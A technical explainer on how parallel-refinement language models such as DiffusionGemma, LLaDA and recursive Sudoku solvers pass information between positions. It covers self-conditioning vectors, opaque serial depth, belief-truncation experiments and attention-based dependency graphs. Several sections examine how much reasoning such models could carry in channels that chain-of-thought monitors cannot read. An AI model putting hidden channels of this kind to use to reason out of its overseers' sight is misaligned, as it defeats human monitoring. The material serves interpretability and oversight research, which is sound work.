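# Interpreting parallel iterative refinement as message passing between token positions

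## How models that refine all positions in parallel compute

Most large language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. These autoregressive models compute a probability distribution over the next token from all the tokens before it, pick a token, append it and repeat. The probability of a sequence x of L tokens therefore factorises as p(x) = p(x¹) · p(x² | x¹) · … · p(xᴸ | x¹, …, xᴸ⁻¹). The model produces tokens in the order they appear in the text and never changes them afterwards.

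A non-autoregressive model predicts many positions at once and may revise them. It makes several passes over its canvas, the block of positions it is refining. Each pass, one full application of the model to all positions, is a refinement step. Diffusion language models produce text this way, and small recursive networks solve Sudoku grids and mazes in much the same way. An autoregressive model needs one pass per token. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of refinement steps does not depend on the length of the text, so a model can take far fewer steps than there are tokens, or more if the problem is hard. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model with a canvas of 256 tokens, takes about 12 steps on average.

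When a model refines all positions in parallel, reading its output from left to right no longer shows how the model reached it. In the Google DeepMind study *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (June 2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 4, its top prediction for the answer was 9. Over the next three steps, as the model filled in the reasoning, the answer changed to 8. The researchers argue that because every prediction can change at every step, the model has the capacity to carry out "complicated distributed algorithms" as it refines. This matters because much current monitoring of AI systems for misbehaviour relies on reading their written reasoning.

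One way to explain such a computation is to treat the positions as nodes that pass messages. A message is information computed at one position that changes the state of another. Whether this explanation helps depends on the details of the refinement loop, which differ between three kinds of model.

### Masked diffusion

A masked diffusion model starts from a canvas of mask symbols and replaces some of them with tokens at each step, usually for good. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one with 8 billion parameters, called LLaDA. For each training text they drew a masking ratio t between 0 and 1, masked each token with probability t, and had the network guess the hidden tokens from the visible ones. The loss is

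−E[ (1/t) Σᵢ 1[xₜⁱ = mask] · log p(x₀ⁱ | xₜ) ],

where x₀ is the clean text and xₜ the masked one. Only masked positions count, and the factor 1/t makes up for how few of them there are when t is small.

Generation reverses the masking process. The response starts fully masked at t = 1. In a step from time t to an earlier time s, the network predicts every masked position simultaneously. The sampler then turns a fraction s/t of those predictions back into masks and keeps the rest. With eight positions and four equal steps, it keeps two of the eight predictions in the step from t = 1 to t = 0.75. The network then predicts the six masked positions again, and the sampler remasks two thirds of them and keeps two more. After four steps, all eight positions are filled.

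In theory, the predictions to remask should be chosen at random, in which case the fractions hold only on average. Nie and colleagues also tried remasking the least confident predictions. With the instruction-tuned model, this rule alone produced far too many end-of-text tokens, so they divided the response into blocks and filled them from left to right.

Once a token is committed, it keeps its value with probability 1, so it can influence other positions but nothing can influence it. A position that reverts to a mask keeps no trace of the rejected prediction. The network receives only the prompt and the canvas, not its own earlier outputs or the time t.

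Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scaled up the design in *LLaDA MoE v2*, training a 30-billion-parameter masked model from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens. Some newer samplers can change tokens they have already filled in, so an analyst has to check which sampler is running. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, use two confidence thresholds. The sampler fills in a mask when the top prediction exceeds the first threshold, and replaces a visible token when a different candidate exceeds the second. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes samplers that turn visible tokens back into masks, either with a uniform probability (ReMDM) or according to scores from a specially trained component (PRISM).

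### Diffusion from random tokens

DiffusionGemma has no mask symbol. Its canvas starts as 256 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and noise at any later point is again a random token, so the network has to work out which tokens are noise. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* gives the reason for the change: in masked diffusion a word, once placed, cannot change when the context around it does. As Engels and colleagues describe the sampling loop, one step goes like this:

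1. The network reads the canvas and the stored prompt, and computes a score for every vocabulary item at every position.
2. The sampler divides the scores by a temperature, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the run, and converts them to probabilities. The distribution that a position now holds over its possible values is its belief.
3. The sampler draws a candidate token at each position, independently of the others.
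4. It keeps the candidates at positions with sharp beliefs and puts a fresh random token everywhere else.
5. At each position it averages the vectors that represent the vocabulary items, weighted by the belief. The next step passes this average through a small network and adds it to the vector of whatever token now stands there.

Feeding predicted distributions from one refinement step into the next in this way is self-conditioning.

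The sampler uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, to decide which candidates to keep. It sorts the positions from lowest entropy to highest and accepts the longest initial run whose entropies, excluding the largest, sum to at most 0.1. For example, if five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.4 and 1.2, the sampler accepts the first four because 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.09, even though the fourth is fairly uncertain. Including the fifth would raise the sum to 0.49, so that position gets a random token.

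The sampler repeats this selection at every step, so it may reject at step 4 a token that it kept at step 3. A rejected position gets an uninformative random token, but its self-conditioning vector still carries the belief, whereas in LLaDA the position would start again from nothing. The loop ends when entropy is low and the predictions have stopped changing, or after 48 steps. The output is the most probable token at each position. For longer answers, the model appends the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one. It is therefore autoregressive across canvases, and later text can alter earlier text only within a canvas.

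### Recursive models

A recursive model is a small network applied repeatedly to its own hidden state. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has two layers. It holds three vectors for every position (in Sudoku, every cell): the question x, the current answer y and a working state z. In each round, the network updates the working state six times, with z ← net(x + y + z), and then the answer once, with y ← net(y + z). Three rounds, or 21 runs of the network, make up one refinement step. The model takes up to 16 refinement steps, carrying y and z from each to the next. An output layer turns y into a symbol at each position.

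*Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) writes the same update for a single position i, roughly as z⁽ⁱ⁾ ← [net(z + y + x)]⁽ⁱ⁾. This has the form of a message-passing rule, because the new state at i is one row of an output that depends on the states at all positions. TRM draws no samples, so the same puzzle always gives the same trajectory, and it never commits any position to a fixed value.

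TRM simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter model trained on about 1,000 examples (*Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2025). HRM has two four-layer networks. In each cycle, the low-level network runs twice and the high-level network runs once, and each refinement step contains two cycles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the number of wrong cells falls steadily over HRM's 16 steps, while the number for a plain Transformer without recurrence stays above 30.

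Models differ in how much their accuracy depends on repeating refinement steps and how much on the recursion inside each step. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an ARC Prize Foundation analysis of HRM on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. Training over repeated refinement steps raised HRM's accuracy from 19% to 39%, whereas the recursion inside each step raised it only from 35.7% to 39%. The inner loop matters more in TRM, where cutting it from 21 network runs to 6 lowered accuracy on a set of very hard Sudokus from 87.4% to 73.7%.

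### Two scales of exchange

Inside a refinement step, positions exchange information through attention layers. At each layer, position i compares its query vector with a key vector from every position j to get a weight αᵢⱼ. It then adds the sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ to its state, where vⱼ is a value vector from j. The weights depend on the canvas's current contents. An autoregressive model excludes positions to the right of i from the sum, but LLaDA includes positions on both sides, as described in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025). LLaDA has 32 layers, so a single refinement step contains 32 rounds of exchange.

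Models can also mix positions without attention. The version of TRM that scored 87.4% on Sudoku replaces attention with a small network whose connections between cells are fixed after training. With attention, TRM scored 74.7%. On 30 × 30 mazes, however, it scored 85.3% with attention and zero without. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the Sudoku result to the small, fixed-size grid. It may also help that the same cells constrain each other in every Sudoku, which is not true of mazes.

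Between refinement steps, each position carries information forward in its state to the same position at the next step. Positions exchange information again when the network next runs.

| Kind of model | What a position carries to the next step | What can happen to it between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion | a token or a mask | the sampler commits some tokens, usually for good |
| Random-token diffusion with self-conditioning | a token and a vector summarising its belief | the sampler keeps or randomises the token, every time |
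| Recursive | the vectors y and z | nothing |

Two positions might exchange information five times over five refinement steps, which would leave a record on the canvas, or over five layers of a single step, which would not. Sampling also interrupts the exchange, because positions that draw their tokens in the same step cannot take account of each other's draws, and any conflict can only be resolved in a later step. Self-conditioning vectors might carry further messages that the canvas doesn't show, though Engels and colleagues could replace DiffusionGemma's vectors with a few likely tokens per position without reducing benchmark performance.

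### The four parts of a message-passing account

A message-passing account has to specify a graph, a state, an update rule and a schedule. The graph records which positions can send to which. The state is what each position holds between updates. The update rule computes a position's next state from its own state and the states it receives, sᵢ ← f(sᵢ, {sⱼ : j sends to i}). The schedule determines whether positions apply the rule all together, in some order, or only where a confidence threshold allows. Three older fields offer ready-made accounts, and each specifies different parts.

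Belief propagation (BP) computes or approximates the distribution of each variable in a system of constraints. The graph comes from the problem, the state consists of messages about how likely each value is, and the update rule follows from probability theory. The user chooses the schedule. The results are exact if the graph has no loops.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells update at once by the same rule, which sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its near neighbours. Conway's Game of Life is a familiar example. The graph connecting the cells, the type of state and the update schedule are fixed in advance, so only the rule is left to infer.

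In a distributed protocol, processors that each hold only part of the input exchange messages to reach a joint result, such as electing a leader. In the synchronous version, the graph is the network, the schedule runs in rounds, and the designer chooses the states and the rule. Researchers study how many rounds a task needs, given that information crosses at most one edge per round.

### When an account explains something

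Every model described above fits the four-part template if the graph joins every position to every other, the state is whatever the loop carries, the update rule is the trained network, and the schedule is the sampler. This description is true by construction, so it rules nothing out. To explain anything, an account has to specify something narrower, such as a sparser graph or a simpler rule. It should then predict behaviour on cases not used to build it, stay accurate under interventions, and do better than a simpler account.

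The order of events that Engels and colleagues observed on the square-number prompt could arise because the reasoning positions sent a message to the answer position, or merely because the network had more steps to work on the answer. On new prompts, the message account predicts that answers settle after the relevant reasoning has settled. An intervention would test the two explanations more directly. A researcher could overwrite the reasoning partway through with reasoning about a different range and leave the rest of the state alone. The answer should then change to match if it depends on the reasoning, and stay the same if it had been improving on its own. This technique is called activation patching, which means replacing or disturbing an internal state and measuring what changes downstream. Engels and colleagues list its use across denoising steps (their term for a diffusion model's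 refinement steps) among the open problems.

HRM shows why explanations of a model should be compared with simpler ones. Its designers justified the two modules by analogy with the brain, with a fast module working out details under a slow one that plans. A critical follow-up, *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), found that eight layers of the low-level module alone performed about as well as four layers of each. Jolicoeur-Martineau also explained the model without a hierarchy, treating the high-level state as the current answer and the low-level state as working memory. A single network in both roles scored 87.4% on the hard Sudokus, compared with 82.4% for two separate networks. Keeping two states did matter, since accuracy fell to 71.9% with one and to 77.6% with seven. All of these comparisons are between separately trained networks, so they provide evidence about why the design works,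 but much less about what a particular trained HRM does with a particular puzzle. Finding that out requires interventions on that network.

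## Deciding what counts as a message between positions and steps

To describe a refining model as nodes that pass messages, an analyst first has to decide what state each node holds. The usual candidates are the token on the canvas, the belief at that position, and the hidden vector the network computes there. Anything the chosen state leaves out can still carry messages, and the analysis will then miss those messages or attribute them to something else.

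One way to check a choice of state is to test whether it is complete. Suppose two runs share the same prompt, step number, current state and future random draws. If their next states can still differ, the chosen state omits information that passes between steps. The canvas alone is a complete state for LLaDA but not for DiffusionGemma, because DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors also carry information from one step to the next.

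Tokens are easy to read, but they record only which option was sampled. A position where the model gave one word 51% and another 49% looks the same as a position where it was certain. A rejected position in DiffusionGemma holds a random token, which shows even less about what the model predicted there.

Beliefs fill this gap but don't record which tokens were sampled, so two runs with identical beliefs can diverge when the sampler picks different tokens. Beliefs also show only what a position predicts about itself. For example, a Sudoku cell might compute that its row still lacks a 7, which could improve predictions for other cells in the row without changing its own.

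Hidden vectors capture nearly all of what the network computes, but nobody can read them directly. An account that tracks every one of them also nearly restates the network.

### DiffusionGemma's bottleneck

Besides the canvas, DiffusionGemma passes its self-conditioning vectors from one step to the next. Engels and colleagues write the vectors from step t as a matrix S with one row per position:

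Sᵗ = softmax(ℓᵗ / τₜ) · W,

where ℓᵗ holds the scores for every vocabulary item, τₜ is the temperature, and W is the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary item. If a position gives 0.6 to "river", 0.3 to "stream" and 0.1 to "lake", its row is 0.6·e(river) + 0.3·e(stream) + 0.1·e(lake).

We can reconstruct S from a log of the beliefs, so S carries no information that the beliefs lack. We can't recover the beliefs from S, because the vocabulary has far more items than the vectors have dimensions, and many different beliefs therefore give the same vector. A belief assigns a number to every item in the vocabulary, so a network could in principle hide a lot of information in the small numbers.

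The channel between canvases is narrower because only tokens pass from one canvas to the next. According to Google, the model processes the finished canvas with causal attention, in which each token attends only to earlier ones. S starts at zero on each new canvas, so a chain of messages through S can last at most the 48 steps of a single canvas.

### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through an interpretable intermediate state. It can be used to measure how much depends on whether S is readable. To calculate it, one writes the whole computation, including repeated runs of the network, as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, marks the interpretable nodes, and finds the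 longest path that avoids them.

Adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels, because a circuit can add them in pairs. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the first layer needs a multiplication and an activation, for a depth of 2. The second needs a multiplication, two levels of addition and an activation, for a depth of 4. The output needs a multiplication and two levels of addition, for a depth of 3 and a total of 9. The formal definition takes the minimum depth over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function. Nobody can search them all, so in practice the calculation gives an upper bound.

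In an ordinary autoregressive model every output token counts as interpretable, so the depth is that of one pass through the network, however much text the model writes. Engels and colleagues compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model that Google adapted to make it, at a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
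| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if S is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if S is unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes all 48 steps. With the more usual 12 to 16, the depth would be about a third as large. The automatic calculator also overcounts depth for models of this type because it includes a sorting operation used only for efficiency, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute numbers. Depth measures how much unread reasoning a model could do, and the model may do far less.

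The right ratio is 28.6 or 1.1, depending on what counts as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at the node, or whether training optimised the node to imitate human text.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) make the second test stricter in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. A node qualifies only if its outputs got their meaning from pre-training on human-understandable material, and if nobody has since enlarged the set of possible outputs or changed the kind of data they represent. The paper explicitly excludes superpositions of tokens and sums of several token embeddings. S therefore appears to fail, even if it contains only a few tokens, and the larger ratio would apply.

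Developers can apply this rule before training a model to judge what its architecture might allow. Someone trying to explain a computation in an existing model can test the channel directly.

### Cutting the belief down to a few tokens

Engels and colleagues tested whether S could do its job with only a few tokens per position. They altered the belief before it became a vector, at every position and every step:

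1. Choose which tokens to keep, either the k most probable or all those with a probability of at least p.
2. Leave the probabilities of those tokens unchanged.
3. Add up the probability of all the other tokens and spread it evenly over them.

Suppose p is 0.03 and a belief has probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02, plus a long tail that adds up to 0.02. The first three tokens keep their probabilities, and every other token in the vocabulary gets an equal share of the remaining 0.04. Those other tokens then contribute roughly 0.04 times the average token vector, however the 0.04 was distributed before, so they can no longer carry a specific message.

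The altered model matched the unmodified one on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks when it kept either the top 8 tokens or all tokens above 0.03.

A belief with only a few tokens is still unreadable if those tokens mean nothing in context. To see what they were, the researchers ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They let it run for all 48 steps on each canvas and generate up to 1,024 tokens per response. They put each retained token into the first of these categories that fitted:

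- the final token at the same position
- the final token at a position up to 10 places away
- a token similar to the final one at the same position, meaning one of its 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding matrix
- a token similar to a final one nearby
- other

With the 0.03 cutoff, more than 85% of tokens fell into the first four categories even in the earliest steps. Most of them look like predictions about the text, including words that are likely to appear nearby but whose positions are not yet settled. With the top-8 rule, many tokens late in the run fell into "other". By then the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token, so the other seven have very little. Those seven are probably noise, but the experiment cannot rule out that they carry information.

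The 85% figure is hard to interpret without a chance rate. A token can match any of 21 positions, and each position accepts its final token plus 50 neighbours, so up to 1,071 different tokens could count as explained. Common words and punctuation would often match by chance. Comparing the retained tokens with the final text of an unrelated response would show how often. The chat prompts also differ from the benchmarks used in the truncation experiment, so the tokens that matter in a hard mathematics problem may be less readable than those retained for the chat prompts.

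Some tokens in "other" may be readable, though. In their summary of the work, Engels, McDougall and colleagues suggest these could be guesses at another meaning of the sentence, or intermediate results that the model uses to reason.

Keeping fewer than the 8 most probable tokens at each position lowered benchmark scores, which might mean that the model needs the discarded probabilities. A follow-up study found that in those runs the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. The researchers then doubled the number of steps from 48 to 96, raised the temperature range from 0.8–0.4 to 1.0–0.5, and lowered the entropy bound from 0.1 to 0.02 so that the sampler accepted fewer uncertain tokens at once. With these settings, the model largely kept its performance even with only the most probable token at each position.

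Much of the loss therefore came from how the sampler handled unfamiliar inputs. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this cause, though, because 96 steps also give the canvas more opportunities to carry information that S no longer carries.

### A runner-up that changes the answer

Average scores can hide tasks that depend on the rest of the belief. The follow-up researchers looked for such a task and found one in letter arithmetic. They asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter between A and W, write it, and then write the letter three places later. Without intervention, it answered G, J. Partway through a run, they added probability to a different letter at the first position while keeping G the most likely letter, and measured how the belief about the second letter changed.

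The added probability mainly affected the matching answer. In one example, the researchers added probability to H, and one step later the second letter switched from J to K. A log of top predictions would not have shown the cause, because G was still the top letter at the first position. When the researchers added several runner-up letters at once, the matching answers all became more likely, and this happened more often than chance would predict.

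They suggest a simple mechanism. If the network represents letters as points on a circle, moving three places along the alphabet is a rotation R by 3/26 of a full turn. Rotation is linear, so

R(0.6·g + 0.4·h) = 0.6·R(g) + 0.4·R(h),

where g and h are the vectors for G and H. A blend of G and H becomes the same blend of J and K, and the network does not have to process the letters separately.

The researchers found no significant effect when the task was to multiply by three or take an absolute value. Neither operation is a rotation, so these null results fit the proposed mechanism, although they could also arise if the model were worse at those tasks. The researchers could not easily find similar parallel computation in other settings.

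The experiment shows that the model can use a runner-up when someone strengthens it. There is less evidence that the model does so without that intervention. The follow-up reports one case, a word-level palindrome, in which removing the runner-up's probability could stop it from overtaking the leading answer.

### Hidden work at masked positions

Masked diffusion models discard far more between steps, because they keep nothing computed at a position that stays masked. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (Rozonover, Minniti and colleagues, 2026) calls this the hard reset problem. *MetaState* (2026) calls it the Information Island issue and adds a persistent memory to address it.

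Within a step, however, masked positions attend to each other, and the canvas reveals little of that exchange.

In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) studied how masked positions contribute to computation in models that fill in one token per step. The other masked positions also take part in the computation, but the sampler does not use their predictions in that step. The paper calls these positions latent tokens. To test whether they matter, the researchers trained a comparison model in which each masked position could attend only to itself and to visible tokens. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to match people with attributes from a list of clues, but the comparison model processed only about half as many tokens.

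Separately trained networks can differ in other ways, so a second experiment provides better evidence. He and colleagues used a model in which masked positions attend to other masked positions only if those come earlier in the input. They could vary the number of latent tokens without retraining by moving masked positions in front of the target. More latent tokens usually meant higher accuracy on puzzles. On ordinary text, adding latent tokens lowered perplexity, here a measure of how unlikely the generated text is under another language model, from about 48 to 40. The main exception was a model trained directly on Sudoku puzzles, which showed no strong trend.

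Extra positions also add computation, which might help on its own. He and colleagues tested this on 36 × 36 Sudoku grids, using autoregressive models with additional masked positions. Quality rose with the number of positions when they trained every position to predict its own token, but fell when they trained only the next token's prediction. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the positions predicting their own tokens, which is consistent with message passing. The experiments do not show which positions exchange messages or what the messages contain.

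### Channels that carry hidden vectors forward

LLaDA partly makes up for the reset by computing similar vectors again. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared each position's final-layer vectors at consecutive steps on ten mathematics problems. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was roughly 0.96 to 0.99. This is less surprising given that the sampler filled in only two tokens per step on average, so the network's input barely changed.

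Zhong and colleagues still improved results by carrying the vectors forward. They added a module that let each step attend to the previous step's final vectors, and fine-tuned the model to use it. With 128-token responses and one step per token, the instruction-tuned LLaDA's score rose from 23.4% to 38.3% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and from 70.4% to 74.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they trained only the new module, the scores were 23.1% on Countdown and 72.0% on GSM8K. Some of the gain may therefore come from fine-tuning the rest of the network, although the module alone did improve the Countdown score with half as many steps.

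Rozonover and colleagues went further and trained the network to produce vectors that would be useful later. Their Relay method adds the previous step's final vectors h to the input of the next:

hₖ₊₁ = f(Emb(xₖ) + R(hₖ)),

where xₖ is the canvas, Emb converts tokens to vectors, R is a small learned module and f is the main network. The output layer reads the beliefs from hₖ₊₁. During training, the model runs two steps in a row, and the error at the second step also adjusts how the first step computes h.

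They tested the parts of the method separately on very hard Sudokus, using small networks of about 7 million parameters:

| Training method | Puzzles solved | Average network runs per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 20.3% | 13.8 |
| Practice in the order the model itself would fill cells | 38.7% | 12.5 |
| The same, with h carried forward | 58.4% | 7.6 |
| The same, with h also trained for later use | 62.7% | 7.4 |

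Simply having the channel accounted for most of the improvement. On a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the channel reduced the number of steps more than it raised accuracy. Relay scored 42.1% on the HumanEval coding benchmark with 88 network runs per problem, while a model with the same kind of training but no relay scored 42.7% with 118 runs.

When a model has a relay channel, the canvas alone is not its complete state. The channel is also likely to be harder to read than DiffusionGemma's S, because each row of S has to be an average of token vectors, whereas training can give h any useful form. In Sudoku the output layer needs to distinguish only a handful of symbols, so the vector has ample capacity for other information, as Rozonover and colleagues note. An analyst who reads only the predicted digit could miss most of the message.

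Training h for later use also reduced Sudoku rule violations during solving, from 1.06 to 0.90 per puzzle on a subset solvable by deduction. So the vectors may carry information about constraints, but Rozonover and colleagues do not establish what the vectors encode.

### Checklist for choosing the state

1. **List everything that crosses from one step to the next.** The sampling code is the best guide. Include the step number if the temperature depends on it. Then save the state partway through a run, restore it and repeat the next step with the same random seed. If the result differs, the list is missing something.
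2. **Log the beliefs and the sampler's decisions as well as the canvas.** Record the scores at each position, the tokens drawn, the positions accepted and the random seed. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, logged DiffusionGemma's acceptances by attaching code to its sampler. They found that it accepted about 13 to 26 content tokens per call, so acceptance order alone often cannot show which token influenced which. In a masked model, also save the hidden vectors at masked positions, because the canvas keeps no trace of them.
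3. **Truncate the beliefs at several levels.** For DiffusionGemma, a cutoff of 0.03, the top 8 tokens and the top token alone are natural choices. Look at individual problems as well as averages, since a channel that matters on a few tasks may hardly affect a benchmark score.
4. **Check whether a drop in performance is a false alarm.** A network may fail after truncation because the altered input looks unlike anything in its training, even if the missing information was useless. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that spreading probability evenly could exaggerate the damage in this way. They suggest other fillers, such as removing the remaining tokens altogether or giving them their usual frequencies in text.

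Endless repetition is stronger evidence of a false alarm than a coherent wrong answer is. Damage that depends heavily on the filler, or that disappears under a gentler sampler, also suggests a false alarm. A more direct control replaces the tail of each belief with a tail from an unrelated run, scaled to the same total probability. The input then looks more natural but no longer carries this run's message. If the model still works with borrowed tails but fails with flat ones, the flattening probably caused the damage.

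## Mapping which positions influence which

Once an analyst has chosen a state for the message-passing account, they must choose between two graphs. The dependency graph joins positions whose values are statistically dependent given the rest, so it describes the model's output distribution. It is needed when sampling several tokens at once, to avoid drawing tokens that clash. The influence graph joins positions where changing the state of one changes the later state of the other. It describes the computation, so it is the graph needed to explain how the model reached its answer.

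### A sum where the two graphs differ

Suppose a model writes three digits a, b and c, each 0, 1 or 2, where c must equal a + b modulo 3. All nine valid combinations are equally likely. Once we know any one digit, the other two determine each other, so the dependency graph is a triangle.

The network might use fewer connections. Suppose positions a and b exchange vectors only with c. If b holds 2 and c holds 0, c can compute 0 − 2 = 1 (modulo 3) and pass the result to a. Over one round of exchange, the influence graph has edges a–c and b–c but no edge a–b.

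Influence can also exist without dependency. If the prompt says that a is 1 and b is 2, only one output is possible, so every value in it is a constant. Constants can't depend on each other, so the dependency graph has no edges. But the network may still compute another value, c, by reading the states at a and b, and corrupting either state would then change c.

### Attention maps

Attention weights are the cheapest evidence, because the network computes them anyway. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, use them to decide which tokens a masked diffusion model can fill in together. They treat the masked positions as a Markov random field, a graph in which any two unconnected variables are independent given all the others. The score for an edge is

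sᵢⱼ = ½(αᵢⱼ + αⱼᵢ),

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, averaged over all heads and the last 30% of layers. Two positions are connected if their score exceeds a threshold. At each step, the sampler does the following:

1. It sorts the masked positions by total edge score multiplied by confidence.
2. It goes down the list and accepts every position that has no edge to one already accepted.
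3. It fills in the accepted positions, which form an independent set, and computes a new graph.

Well-connected positions are filled in first because the other positions depend largely on them. A confidence threshold of 0.9 speeds up the second half of the run.

To check the edges, Kim and colleagues trained 30 small models on sequences with a known dependency graph. Each sequence had five random digits and four sums of neighbouring digits modulo 3, so its graph was a chain of triangles like the one above. A true edge had a higher score than a non-edge about 93% of the time. With attention from the first layer alone, this fell to 73%. But the graph was the same in every training sequence, so the models could have learned a fixed pattern of attention between positions, and the test doesn't show that attention tracks dependencies that change with content.

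The sampler works well when parts of the text are nearly independent. Kim and colleagues put five unrelated trivia questions in each prompt and had LLaDA answer them together. It got 52.1% right in 66 steps, compared with 52.6% in 256 steps when it filled in one token at a time. On a set of Latin squares and small Sudokus, where the constraints are dense, the sampler scored 27.3%, slightly below the 29.6% scored by one that used only a confidence threshold.

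*DAWN* (2026) tests the edges more directly. It compares attention-linked pairs of masked positions in LLaDA with unlinked pairs, on 100 mathematics problems and 100 coding problems. Linked pairs consistently showed stronger coupling in the model's predictions. It would be better to match the pairs for distance in any repeat of this test, since nearby tokens tend both to attend to each other and to depend on each other.

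A token can receive high attention and still have little influence. A position's attention weights must sum to 1, so even when no token is useful to it, the weight has to go somewhere. It often goes to an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), masking the top sinks during generation causes only minor drops in the performance of masked diffusion models. Trained models can develop attention maps that mirror the tree used to generate their data, but an analyst has to confirm each match by intervening on the model.

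### Revealing one position and measuring another

A more direct approach is to fill in one masked position and see how much the belief at another changes. Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, define a dependency matrix with entries

Dᵢⱼ = E[ TV( p(xᵢ | visible), p(xᵢ | visible, xⱼ) ) ].

The expectation is over tokens xⱼ drawn from the model's belief at j. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If conditioning on xⱼ turns a 50/50 belief at i into certainty, the distance is 0.5. The matrix need not be symmetric.

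This measures how a token influences a belief by any route. It does not capture the hidden vectors that masked positions exchange before the sampler fills in any tokens. He and colleagues found that this exchange improves puzzle accuracy.

Measuring D takes one extra network run for every masked position. Ringel and colleagues avoid this by training a small predictor on about 500,000 examples to estimate the whole matrix from the final hidden vectors of a single run. Their sampler, DEMASK, starts with the leftmost masked position. It then keeps adding the high-confidence position that depends least on those already chosen, until the total dependency would exceed 0.04.

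On Dream, a masked diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, DEMASK averaged 53.3% on three benchmarks. A sampler that filled in the lowest-entropy token at each step scored 51.8%, and DEMASK ran 1.9 times as fast. Filling in one token at a time from left to right scored 53.0%, so the gain in accuracy may come mostly from starting on the left. The dependency estimates matter more for speed, since the entropy sampler's score fell to 38.2% when it filled in two tokens per step without them.

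Ringel and colleagues prove that the total bounds the error from drawing tokens independently if the matrix is exact and revealing several tokens together never has more effect than the sum of their separate effects. The three-digit sum violates the second condition. With all three digits masked, learning a leaves b and c each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, so every entry of D is zero, yet three independent draws satisfy the sum only a third of the time. Once the model has filled in c, learning b determines a, and D for that pair rises from 0 to 2/3.

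In Dream, the assumption failed in fewer than 6% of cases on instruction-following text with up to six revealed tokens. It may fail more often on arithmetic and puzzles, so an analyst should measure the failure rate on the task at hand. Attention did better on the chained sums. In Kim and colleagues' models, it already separated true edges from non-edges at the first step, when every token was masked and revealing any one of them should not have changed the predictions for the others.

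Revealing several positions together can expose influences that revealing them one at a time misses. In *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Berrayana, Malon and colleagues (2026) revealed seven cells together in 120 Sudokus of size 4 × 4 and measured LLaDA's error on an eighth cell. The error was 1.0% when each of the seven shared a row, column or box with the eighth, and 60.2% when none did.

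### The November 2026 critique of attention-based ordering

If a prediction depends on particular tokens, it makes sense to wait for them before committing to it. Zhou, Hu and Huang (2026), in *DOS*, try to do this with attention. Their sampler fills in the masked position m that attends most to visible tokens, as measured by

dep(m) = Σᵤ αₘᵤ, summed over visible positions u.

On GSM8K, LLaDA scored 84.3% with this rule and 31.7% with a rule that filled in the highest-confidence token. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that attention does not necessarily correspond to causal dependency.

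Berrayana and colleagues reran the comparison in November 2026 and added a plain left-to-right baseline. With attention from the first layer, DOS filled in tokens almost exactly from left to right on every task. On LLaDA, its results matched the baseline's on all seven benchmarks under the same settings. Attention in the first layer tends to weaken with distance, which would explain the left-to-right order. The masked position right after the prompt is closest to the visible text, so DOS scores it highest. Once that position is filled in, the next one is closest. Attention from LLaDA's later layers also gave an order close to left-to-right.

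Much of DOS's advantage came from confidence rules producing too many end-of-text tokens. When Berrayana and colleagues applied a fix that postpones these tokens, the confidence rule's GSM8K score on Dream rose from 37.8% to 80.6%, close to DOS's 81.1%. On LLaDA, the fix closed only half the gap, reaching 63.8% against DOS's 77.0%. On 9 × 9 Sudoku, where left-to-right order has no special meaning, LLaDA filled in 21.7% of cells correctly with DOS and 39.6% with the confidence rule.

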